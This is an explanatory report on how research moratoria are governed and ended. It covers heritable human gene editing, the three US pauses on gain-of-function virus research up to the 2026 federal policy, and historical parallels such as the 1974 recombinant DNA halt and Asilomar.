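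The commission left each country to decide, after extensive public dialogue, whether to allow heritable editing. It also proposed a standing international panel of scientists to assess the technology, which would have been the verification body missing since 2015. There is little sign that the panel was ever created. In 2026, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still arguing for credible international oversight in the medical journal JAMA (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, October 2026). The WHO's expert committee published an advisory governance framework in 2021, which governments are free to ignore.

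The third summit met in London in March 2023. In the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), the organisers praised the editing of body cells, which had cured people of once incurable diseases. They called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" (quoted in WNYC's *Ethical concerns temper optimism about gene-editing for human diseases*) because researchers had not established its safety and efficacy and societies had not concluded their debate. This was again a weaker condition than the consensus called for in 2015, since a debate can conclude without agreement. Campaigners from the coalition Stop Designer Babies attended and told Inf'OGM, a French publication on genetic modification, that they were disappointed by how little the summit had discussed the values at stake.

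### Rules with penalties

Only national laws carry penalties, so none of these committees could punish anyone. About 30 countries had banned creating gene-edited babies by 2019, according to WHYY, and many others had no such law. Some European states have signed the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that prohibits heritable genetic changes.

Every year for about a decade, the US Congress has put a clause known as the Aderholt Amendment into the federal spending law. The clause stops the FDA from using its budget to review any study in which researchers deliberately give an embryo a heritable change. Since a clinical trial needs the FDA's review, it is in effect illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause expires with the spending law, so Congress has to renew it for each budget year. It was still in place when Undark reported on it in spring 2026.

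The budget clause expires after a year unless it is renewed, and it doesn't mention safety. The FDA is the obvious body to verify the safety condition in the United States, but the clause prevents it from reading even a company's perfect data. If negotiators left the clause out of a single budget, the ban would end even if editing was still dangerous, and the FDA would have to judge applications without the preparation that earlier ones would have given it.

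A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment came after the twins were born, but it showed other scientists that they might also go to prison if they did the same.

Contracts also restrict heritable editing. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, where scientists developed two of the newer editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for heritable changes in humans. Nonprofit institutions and government agencies don't need a written licence for their internal research, so the restriction applies mainly to companies.

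South Africa nearly loosened its rules through a guideline. Its National Health Research Ethics Council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 opened a wider consultation on whether the country should ever allow the practice, and for what purposes.

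### How close is the technology?

Investors took a new interest in embryo editing in 2025. Reporters identified three American start-ups that wanted to work on it: Preventive, in which Armstrong has invested, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 because of what its co-founder Cathy Tie called "co-founder conflict", not because a regulator acted. Tie has since started another company, Origin Genomics, and says it will work only in the United States and follow US law.

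In May 2025, as companies were starting to organise, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing. They reaffirmed it that November in *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, published by the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, in response to claims that heritable editing should go ahead because "the technology is ready". They said that no current method was precise or predictable enough, and that researchers first needed safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates.

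This safety condition is stricter than the 2020 commission's, which relied mainly on laboratory work with embryos. Macaques take roughly four years to reach breeding age, so watching three generations grow up would take more than a decade. The three bodies estimated in May that the necessary research would take much longer than ten years, so their moratorium would expire before the evidence they asked for could be gathered.

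Others expected faster progress. In June 2025 Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who became an adviser to Preventive a few months later, said the technique was three to five years from being ready for patients. The same month, Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a conference in Berkeley that with enough money one could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. His estimate didn't address when doing so would be safe.

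The best evidence on the question came from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University. Egli's team had tried CRISPR on human embryos about ten years earlier, and it had mostly failed, deleting large pieces of chromosomes. The new experiments used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA and nicks one strand instead of cutting both. Jerabek and colleagues posted the results on 1 June 2026. They had edited PCSK9, a gene linked to high cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, two genes for fetal haemoglobin. They never intended to use any of the embryos for a pregnancy. Their figures can be compared with the commission's list.

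| The 2020 commission's requirement | Jerabek and colleagues' result |
|---|---|
| The intended edit and no other change at the target | PCSK9: both copies edited in 61% of cells, one copy in 23%, neither in 16%, and no stray changes. HBG: extra letters inserted in some cells. |
| No significant excess of off-target changes | PCSK9: one site, in under 1% of the DNA read. HBG: 11 of 14 suspected sites, the worst in about 37%. |
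| No mosaicism from the editing | 7 of 9 embryos were mosaic. |
| Embryos fit for a pregnancy | 8 of 25 reached the later stages when the editor went in as a protein, and 0 of 19 when it went in as RNA. |
| Chromosome errors no more common than in ordinary IVF | The two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells. |

The last row shows the advance. With ordinary CRISPR at the same sites, the team found two large deletions in 24 cells, and more than a third of its tests returned no result, which can mean an even larger piece is missing. With base editing, it found no large deletion in 124 samples for PCSK9. Off-target changes depended heavily on the guide molecule, so choosing it carefully could avoid many of them. Mosaicism remained unsolved, although two older embryos carried the edit uniformly. Jerabek and colleagues thought preventing it would require editing within about five to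 twelve hours of fertilisation, before the egg copies its DNA. They called clinical use premature.

The finding of no deletions also rested on a small sample. If the 124 samples were independent, it would rule out a true rate above about 2.4% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 40 embryos, and cells from the same embryo share its history. If each embryo counts as one sample, the limit rises to about 7%.

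The finding had changed by the time Nature published the study on 9 September. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), which carries Columbia's announcement, reports that large deletions did occur after base editing, though much less often than after CRISPR. Egli said the technique could not currently be used safely in patients, and that he expected the study to discourage anyone from trying. Jerabek added that any editor has to damage DNA to change it, which suggests that engineers can reduce this risk but may not be able to remove it.

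A second group, at the University of Cambridge, reached a compatible result. The university announced in June that the group had used base editing to switch off a gene in human embryos and study its role in development, with less risk of chromosome damage than CRISPR carries. The team wrote that clinical use would need strict ethical review and broad public support, according to Nature Asia (2026). Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise all three summits, told Undark in the spring that the technology was not there yet but was "definitely getting there".

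### A moratorium, a permanent ban or a route out

Supporters of a moratorium want time to gather evidence and build institutions. The three gene-therapy bodies also fear that a disaster with an embryo would turn the public against their own field's treatments for existing patients. But in their November text, they describe heritable editing as "ethically indefensible" and warn that ethical concerns would remain even after long studies in primates. If those concerns are decisive, ten more years of data can't resolve them, and the bodies are in effect asking for a permanent ban.

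People who want a permanent ban can point out that few patients need embryo editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their IVF embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents for whom every embryo would be affected. If editing became routine, parents might also feel obliged to use it. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and is offered a way to change a future child's skin colour. That parent might find the offer abhorrent but still feel that a responsible parent would accept it.

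The need is larger elsewhere. The 2020 commission estimated that India might have as many as 200 couples certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands certain to pass on sickle cell disease. A permanent ban would keep these couples from having a healthy child who is genetically theirs, even if the procedure became safe. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics has compared editing in such cases to a treatment for infertility. Amato would start with these couples, but she can imagine people then arguing that a technique safe enough to prevent disease is safe enough to improve intelligence or athletic ability.

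A third complaint is that the halt offers no practical way to end it. The 2015 committee wanted basic research to continue, yet US law bars federal funding for research with human embryos and stops the FDA from reviewing applications. The technology-transfer office of a Czech chemistry institute, and later the institute's foundation, funded the Columbia experiments, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026). Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who left university research for an embryo-editing company, thinks mosaicism has had too little attention and that a well-funded team could solve it for particular diseases within a few years. If nobody funds that work, a halt that lasts until editing is safe will never end.

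The complaint is strong, but private money may not fix the problem. A dozen American births a year won't repay investors. Berry drew that conclusion in Berkeley, where he showed a slide stating that heritable modification was "only for enhancement", and Bootstrap Bio makes intelligence part of its pitch. The 2020 criteria exclude enhancement. Companies would thus be paying to meet the safety condition for uses that the rest of the rule forbids, and once the technique was safe they would have a strong reason to attack those limits. Public or charitable funding, restricted to the diseases on the commission's list, would avoid that conflict. Opponents could fairly reply that governments rarely pay for a treatment they don't intend to allow.

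The June results reopened the argument about enhancement. Alexis Komor, a scientist in San Diego not involved in the work, said in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* that "the cat's out of the bag". Egli told The New York Times (2026) that a scientist can supply data for the debate but should then let others take over. In November 2026, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical*, the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new molecular methods for undoing edits undermine the prohibition. Their argument bears on one of the older reasons for the halt, the 2015 worry that an edit would be difficult to remove once it had spread. But reversing an edit would presumably mean changing DNA again, so the reversal would have to pass the same safety tests as the first edit.

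### What has kept the halt in place

The norm alone didn't stop He, who went ahead in secret even though the academies had published their conditions and a follow-up report by 2018. Concern for their reputations has probably restrained university scientists more than it restrained him, since his condemnation and prison sentence ended any doubt about how colleagues and courts would react. The three gene-therapy bodies also rely on reputation, and have asked journal editors, funders and regulators to deny recognition to anyone who pursues heritable editing outside the established rules.

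Law appears to have affected companies. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to change the budget clause. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and Berry talked openly of implanting embryos in other countries. They would have little reason to do any of this if American law didn't restrict them. But law doesn't explain why nobody has yet gone to a country without a ban and started a pregnancy there.

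Technical difficulty is the most likely explanation for that. Even a founder who didn't care about societal consensus would face mosaic embryos that no clinic can fully test, and the risk of the company being publicly linked to a sick child. This obstacle is the same in every country and is the original reason for the halt.

The written criteria have had a smaller influence, mostly on people who were already inclined to follow them. Jerabek and colleagues noted that neither of their edits would qualify under the academies' rules. They had chosen the genes because the tools for editing them were already well tested. No regulator has used the criteria to approve or refuse an application. So the halt has held for its original reason, and nobody has yet had to decide what the consensus condition requires.

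The legal and technical barriers could also end at different times. Congress has to renew the budget clause every year, regardless of how safe editing is. If a laboratory solves mosaicism, companies will be able to say that the safety condition is nearly met, and still no one will have the authority to check.

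## What happened to the pauses on gain-of-function virus research?

The United States set up a body to judge dangerous virus experiments, whereas no government has appointed anyone to certify that edited embryos are safe. The virus experiments are part of gain-of-function research, in which scientists change a virus or another pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new kinds of host. Parts of this work have stopped three times since 2012. The first two pauses ended after discussion and new rules. The third began in May 2025, and the government has said it will end once a new review system is running.

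Scientists who do gain-of-function research hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and drugs before an outbreak, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. For instance, if scientists identify the changes that let a bird flu virus spread among mammals, vets who find those changes on a poultry farm will know to raise the alarm. Critics fear that an infected worker could carry an altered virus home and start a pandemic, or that somebody could use published results to make a weapon. Some also doubt the benefits, because a virus in the wild may evolve differently from one in the laboratory.

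For these pauses, reliability mostly means how rarely a pathogen escapes from the laboratory. Better containment would address the fear of accidents but do little about misuse, since an attacker could copy a published result however careful the original laboratory had been. Better technique could therefore remove only some of the reasons for the pauses, as with the halt on gene-edited babies.

### The researchers' own pause

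In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first asked journals to withhold key details and later withdrew the request.

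In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced they would stop such experiments for 60 days, much as molecular biologists had halted some recombinant DNA work in 1974. They wanted time to explain the benefits of their research and to let governments and international organisations review the safety rules.

The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers ended it, writing that they had achieved its aims in some countries and nearly achieved them in others. They asked colleagues who worked in the United States, or elsewhere with American money, to wait until the US government had settled its rules. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two documents the next month with new policies for research on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins. One required the health department to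 review any proposal to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals before the work could receive federal money.

The researchers seem to have kept their promise, although only their reputations bound them. But ending the pause did not depend on any safety criterion, such as laboratories showing that they leaked less often than a stated rate. The pause was meant to allow discussion and give governments time to write rules, and the people who wanted to resume work were the ones who declared those aims achieved.

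### The funding pause of 2014

Several accidents in US government laboratories became public in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

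That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air among mammals. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that can kill people. Officials asked researchers with other funding to pause such experiments voluntarily. An agency head could make an exception for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

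The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy for this kind of research, after a study of the risks and benefits and advice from the biosecurity board. Like the flu researchers' aims, this condition was procedural. Officials could meet it by publishing a policy, whatever the study found.

NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to do the study. The firm's 2016 report, more than 1,000 pages long, mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. It found that some changes would make an escape much more dangerous and that many would add little danger. Gryphon could not reliably estimate how often an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic, because there were too few good records of laboratory accidents.

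The biosecurity board advised in May 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function studies were risky enough to need extra oversight, namely those likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly contagious and highly dangerous in people. It thought some of these studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risks, and it wanted officials to weigh each of the others before funding it.

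In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and added an extra review for grants that proposed making viruses more dangerous, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). The pause was meant to last until the government had a policy, and it now had one, so on its own terms the lifting was planned. But the government had paused the research because it did not know whether the benefits justified the risks, and it let the research resume by assigning that question to a committee.

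### A review that few projects reached

The committee belonged to the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. Its members were federal officials with expertise in fields such as biosafety, public health, ethics and law. The department did not publish their names, assessments or reasons. In 2018 the committee approved two projects, from the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose experiments had started the dispute. The public learned of the approvals in February 2019, when the journal Science reported them.

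Only three projects are known to have reached the committee in its first five years. It could review only projects referred to it by the agency considering the grant, usually NIH. Agency staff therefore had to judge the risks of work that their own institute had already rated as good science and wanted to fund.

The definition also left most work outside review. A project needed review only if scientists could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a pathogen that was probably both highly contagious and highly virulent in people. The rules excluded unaltered natural viruses, surveillance such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and vaccine development and production.

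In one disputed decision, NIH did not send the committee a set of experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, paid for with an NIH grant. NIH explained in 2021 that the viruses fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that they could infect people. The bat viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The explanation exposed a weakness in the rule, because researchers often alter an animal virus to find out whether it could infect people, and they can't know the answer beforehand.

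A second dispute began in 2022, when NIH rebuked Boston University for not seeking permission before scientists there altered the COVID virus and tested it on mice. The altered strain was less lethal than the original, as Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) pointed out, and the headlines about a deadly new virus were wrong. Critics of the rules could reply that a good outcome doesn't show that the university was right to go ahead without asking, since reviewers have to judge an experiment before anyone knows the result.

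Defenders of a narrow definition worried that a broader one would delay ordinary work. Flu vaccine makers routinely adapt viruses to grow well in eggs or cells, and laboratories test new variants against existing antibodies as soon as they appear. If each of these jobs needed months of federal review, vaccines could arrive late. In 2023 the biosecurity board proposed widening the definition and dropping the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, and many virologists objected.

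NIH and its critics both had a reasonable case, but the public record did not contain enough information to show whether the system was working. Three referrals in five years might mean that very little dangerous work was going on, or that NIH staff were failing to refer most of it. Outsiders would have needed a list of the projects that staff had considered and not referred, with the reasons, to tell which was true. Virologists and biosafety experts could then have debated the doubtful cases.

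Some of the secrecy was justified. A detailed account of why an experiment is dangerous may help someone repeat it, unpublished grant proposals contain scientists' best ideas, and reviewers might receive threats if the public knew their names. These are good reasons to cut sensitive passages from a published decision, but they don't explain why the department announced so little about what it had decided. When a pause is followed by public review, researchers can use the decisions to work out where the limit is. When reviews replaced the pause in 2017, the public had to rely on reviewers whose names it didn't know.

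### A compromise overtaken the day before it was due to start

The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about the research in Wuhan led the White House to write new rules, which it released in May 2024. The rules brought more studies under special review but were narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). They divided risky work into "dual use" research, whose results someone could turn into a weapon, and work on pathogens that an experiment might make capable of causing a pandemic. COGR, an association of research universities, told its members to expect to report to NIH annually on the first category and every six months on the second.

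Critics and defenders of the research broadly welcomed the rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long called for stricter control, gave them an A minus in an interview with The New York Times (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He marked them down because the government still would not give the public details of the risky projects it assessed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the rules' success would depend on how officials interpreted them. That July, Lipsitch and two Johns Hopkins colleagues, Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero, argued in an essay that the policy would do much to improve oversight, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024).

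The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace them within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" until the replacement was in place. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Other experts told Science that its wording was vague and could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

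The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises US lawmakers, could not say whether research that the 2024 policy would have covered still fell under the older policies it was meant to replace. On 18 June, NIH issued a notice that defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes an agent more harmful or more transmissible (University of Maine, *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination*, 2025). It asked grantees to check their own projects by 30 June.

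NIH suspended 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH also stopped some antibody studies that had no direct connection to a pathogen. The earlier rules had probably missed some dangerous work, but the new pause stopped work that few people had thought dangerous, as virologists had said broader rules would.

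The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, interviewed Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until the agency let him go that August. He wanted tight restrictions and saw no practical reason the White House could not have met the deadline. The science office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July, almost 11 months late.

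Missing the deadline had few consequences for the White House because the suspension continued, keeping 40 projects frozen whether or not they were dangerous. By contrast, under the sunset clause that the 1997 cloning commission proposed, the cloning ban would have lapsed if the government did nothing.

### From pause to ban

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ends all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research counts as dangerous if it could cause serious harm to society and it seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. Four of the outcomes make the agent more harmful, more stable or contagious, able to infect different hosts or tissues, or harder to detect or treat. Two concern the host, by weakening immunity or vaccines or by making a population more susceptible.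 The last is bringing back an extinct or eradicated pathogen.

A new body must review "potential" dangerous research, meaning work that might lead to one of these outcomes. The 2017 committee asked whether the benefits of a dangerous experiment justified the risk, but the new body has to make sure that an experiment does not fall under the ban. Scientists must submit a plan to reduce the risk, and the government specifies that the plan must change the experiment to avoid the banned outcomes, not provide a way to produce them safely.

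| | 2017 framework | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who flags a project | Staff of the funding agency | The scientist and institution, then the agency | The scientist and institution, under penalty of law, then the agency |
| Who reviews it | Health department officials, unnamed | The federal department paying for it | One body for all agencies, with named members |
| What the public sees | Very little | No detailed account of projects | A yearly report on recommendations, without sensitive details |
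| The riskiest work | Fundable if the benefits justify it | Fundable if the benefits justify it | No federal money |

On paper, the 2026 design partly addresses both earlier complaints. The published names and yearly reports address Lipsitch's objection to secrecy. To address the referral problem, the new body may each year audit up to 25% of the projects that their own scientists have declared harmless. The government set no minimum, however, so the body could audit nothing and still follow the rules.

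Penalties are also heavier. The flu researchers risked only their reputations if they broke their pause. Now a scientist or university that fails to report dangerous work can lose current federal funding and up to five years of future funding, which could be most of a university's research budget. New grants will state that compliance is "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money dishonestly.

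The policy also binds only institutions that receive federal money. Universities that receive it must check all their life sciences research and report risky projects that others fund. The government can only encourage companies and institutes without federal grants to do the same, and it acknowledged that a complete ban would need a new law. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would at least create a permanent review board by statute. A Senate committee passed it by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, but the previous version never reached the Senate floor (Washington Examiner, *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee*, 2025). The American Institute of Physics tracker, *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action on the bill after that vote.

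Purely computational work, including software that designs new forms of a pathogen, remains legal and fundable unless it involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the designed pathogen. The science office is to convene a group to monitor what AI makes possible in biology.

Lipsitch thought that agencies could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The policy's text allows both readings. A ban depends on whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote tells readers to weigh those against possible medical benefits. An official who gives the footnote great weight could approve much of what the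 2017 committee would have approved. One who ignores it could stop a study of drug resistance in a common crop disease, because the policy covers every agent that can harm people, animals or plants. Older rules had concentrated on listed or potentially pandemic pathogens.

Gronvall was harsher, telling reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reported similar warnings from infectious disease specialists, who said the limits fell on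 research that was already carefully regulated.

The government replied that the policy does not stop the development of vaccines and other essential medical products. ASPR, its health preparedness agency, added in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the rules were not intended to impede basic research. But other decisions also constrain surveillance. According to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases in October 2026 but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction researchers considered at odds with the network's purpose.

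### Where the third pause stands

The 2025 suspension continued after the policy came out. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told grantees that it would lift the suspension once departments had issued guidance and the review body existed, and would then process the flagged projects under the new rules. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) told members of FASEB, a federation of biology societies, that those projects would stay frozen until then.

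Counting from 20 July 2026, agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to universities. Another passage of the policy gives departments 180 days to issue their guidance, which would be January 2027. Both autumn dates have passed, and it is unclear whether the agencies met them. Universities also have 180 days to set up their own review panels, and a university cannot send a potentially dangerous proposal to an agency until it has a panel.

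The stated condition for ending the pause is again procedural, and meeting it will not allow all the suspended projects to resume. Some will fall under the ban, and their leaders, who stopped work under what looked like a moratorium, will have waited more than a year to learn that the halt was permanent. The tuberculosis projects have better prospects because most of them seem unlikely to cause an uncontrolled outbreak, but each will need a full assessment by its university and then a review that may take 90 days.

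### Did anyone answer the risk question?

In 2014 the government paused the research because it didn't know whether the benefits justified the risks. By 2026 it was describing "clear cases" in which they do not. No new measurement of the risk explains the change, but a pandemic occurred in between, and its origin is still disputed. Some people suspect an engineered virus, while others point to evidence that it came from animals.

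The most explicit attempt to put a number on the danger dates from the first months of the 2014 pause. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from past infections in high-containment laboratories, which suggested that about 0.2% of laboratories would have one in a given year. They then put the chance that an infection with a highly contagious new flu would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives

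0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

so each year of such work in one laboratory would carry between a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They estimated that the pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability, this comes to an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for every laboratory-year.

Fouchier answered that his laboratory was very different from the average one. His staff were vaccinated and specially trained, and they worked with safeguards that the older records did not reflect. He put the odds lower by many orders of magnitude. Both calculations multiply a string of uncertain numbers, and the dispute is about which laboratories the figures should describe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may be too high for Rotterdam, while Fouchier's is a poor guide to the risk at a less careful laboratory that copies his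 work.

Waiting to see whether a pandemic happens cannot settle how risky the research is. By the rule of three, showing that a laboratory's yearly chance of causing one is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, or 600 years of work by 50 laboratories. Laboratory infections, the first step toward such a pandemic, are much easier to measure. Showing that fewer than one laboratory in 500 has an infection each year would take about 1,500 laboratory-years without an infection, which 300 laboratories could complete in five years.

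Researchers could measure how often containment fails without making any dangerous viruses, because workers in laboratories that handle ordinary pathogens also prick themselves with needles, tear gloves and misread labels, and some catch what they are studying. Unaltered SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing infections spread to people outside the laboratory and killed one of them. These cases show that containment can fail, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without also counting the laboratories and years in which nothing happened.

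The government could have collected such figures during the three-year pause that began in 2014 and made ending it depend partly on them. The 2026 policy requires universities to report risky research that other funders pay for, but not how often their staff become infected.

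## What happens once the technical condition is met?

In the 1970s, biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. They then tested whether a danger they feared was real, and officials relaxed the restrictions as the evidence came in. Restrictions on whaling, nuclear power and embryo research lasted longer.

| Rule | Condition for ending it | Who judged | Result |
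|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Scientists evaluate the hazards better, or find ways to stop the molecules spreading | The scientists themselves, then a committee of their main funder | Ended in 1975, followed by strict rules that officials relaxed up to 1982 |
| Moratorium on commercial whaling, 1982 | Better knowledge of whale stocks, with a reassessment by 1990 | A scientific committee, then governments by a three-quarters vote | Governments accepted the science in 1994 and kept the moratorium |
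| California's ban on new nuclear plants, 1976 | A proven, federally approved way to dispose of the waste | A federal agency, then the state's energy commission | Nobody has certified one, and the ban remains |
| 14-day limit on growing human embryos, in British law since 1990 | None | Parliaments and a professional society | The society dropped the limit in 2021, but several countries had it in law |

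### Recombinant DNA

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to molecules that could spread among bacteria. Scientists usually multiplied recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with bacteria that cause disease. The halt was to last until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The group acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated any danger. Scientists still universally observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

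In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA research. They still had very little data on the risks. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that this had made the participants cautious, but that they wanted most of the work to go ahead behind suitable barriers. The participants sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with its own precautions. At the highest level, a laboratory needed air locks and its staff had to shower on the way out. Precautions would start strict, and scientists would revise the ratings up or down as they learned more. A few experiments, including the copying of toxin genes, stayed on hold.

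The halt therefore ended before anyone had properly evaluated the hazards. The scientists relied on containment, especially on bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. NIH turned the plan into guidelines in June 1976, including a number that a laboratory could check. For one grade of weakened *E. coli*, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take a test of about 300 million bacteria with no survivors, and less than a millilitre of dense culture contains that many.

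NIH had more trouble changing the guidelines than writing them. Donald Fredrickson, its director at the time, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain, K-12, was to cause an epidemic. But NIH had not written a procedure for making changes, so the rules stayed practically frozen for two and a half years, while members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, none of which became law.

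The version NIH released in December 1978 exempted many experiments and set out how to amend the rules. Officials had to publish each proposal 30 days before a committee meeting, discuss it in public and leave the decision to the NIH director. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that in January 1980 NIH lowered the precautions for some work with K-12, which scientists used in about 80% of studies, and that in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether.

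Some of the evidence came from Europe. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, planned experiments to measure the risks, hoping the results would also justify fewer constraints. EMBO's members feared falling behind the Americans, and some suspected that the 1974 halt was a way for American laboratories to keep the technique to themselves.

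In EMBO's main experiment, researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, to bacterial DNA and measured how well the combined molecules infected mouse cells. None was as infective as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. The result is informative even though EMBO wanted looser rules, because the experiment could have shown the opposite. But the results were not ready until about 1980, and NIH had already relaxed its rules on viral DNA in 1978, largely on the advice of virologists who met in Ascot, England, that January.

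Opponents of the research also sued to block an American experiment on the risks, and a court rejected the suit in March 1978. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson wrote that the Asilomar rules themselves limited experiments so severely that they held back measurement of the risks they were meant to control.

At the start, this was mostly scientists judging themselves rather than a planned lifting of restrictions. The people who wanted to do the experiments set the condition and decided when to resume. Some of them also hoped to head off legislation, as the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out. NIH then both funded and policed the research. In 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, with no penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and would chair the 2015 summit on gene editing.

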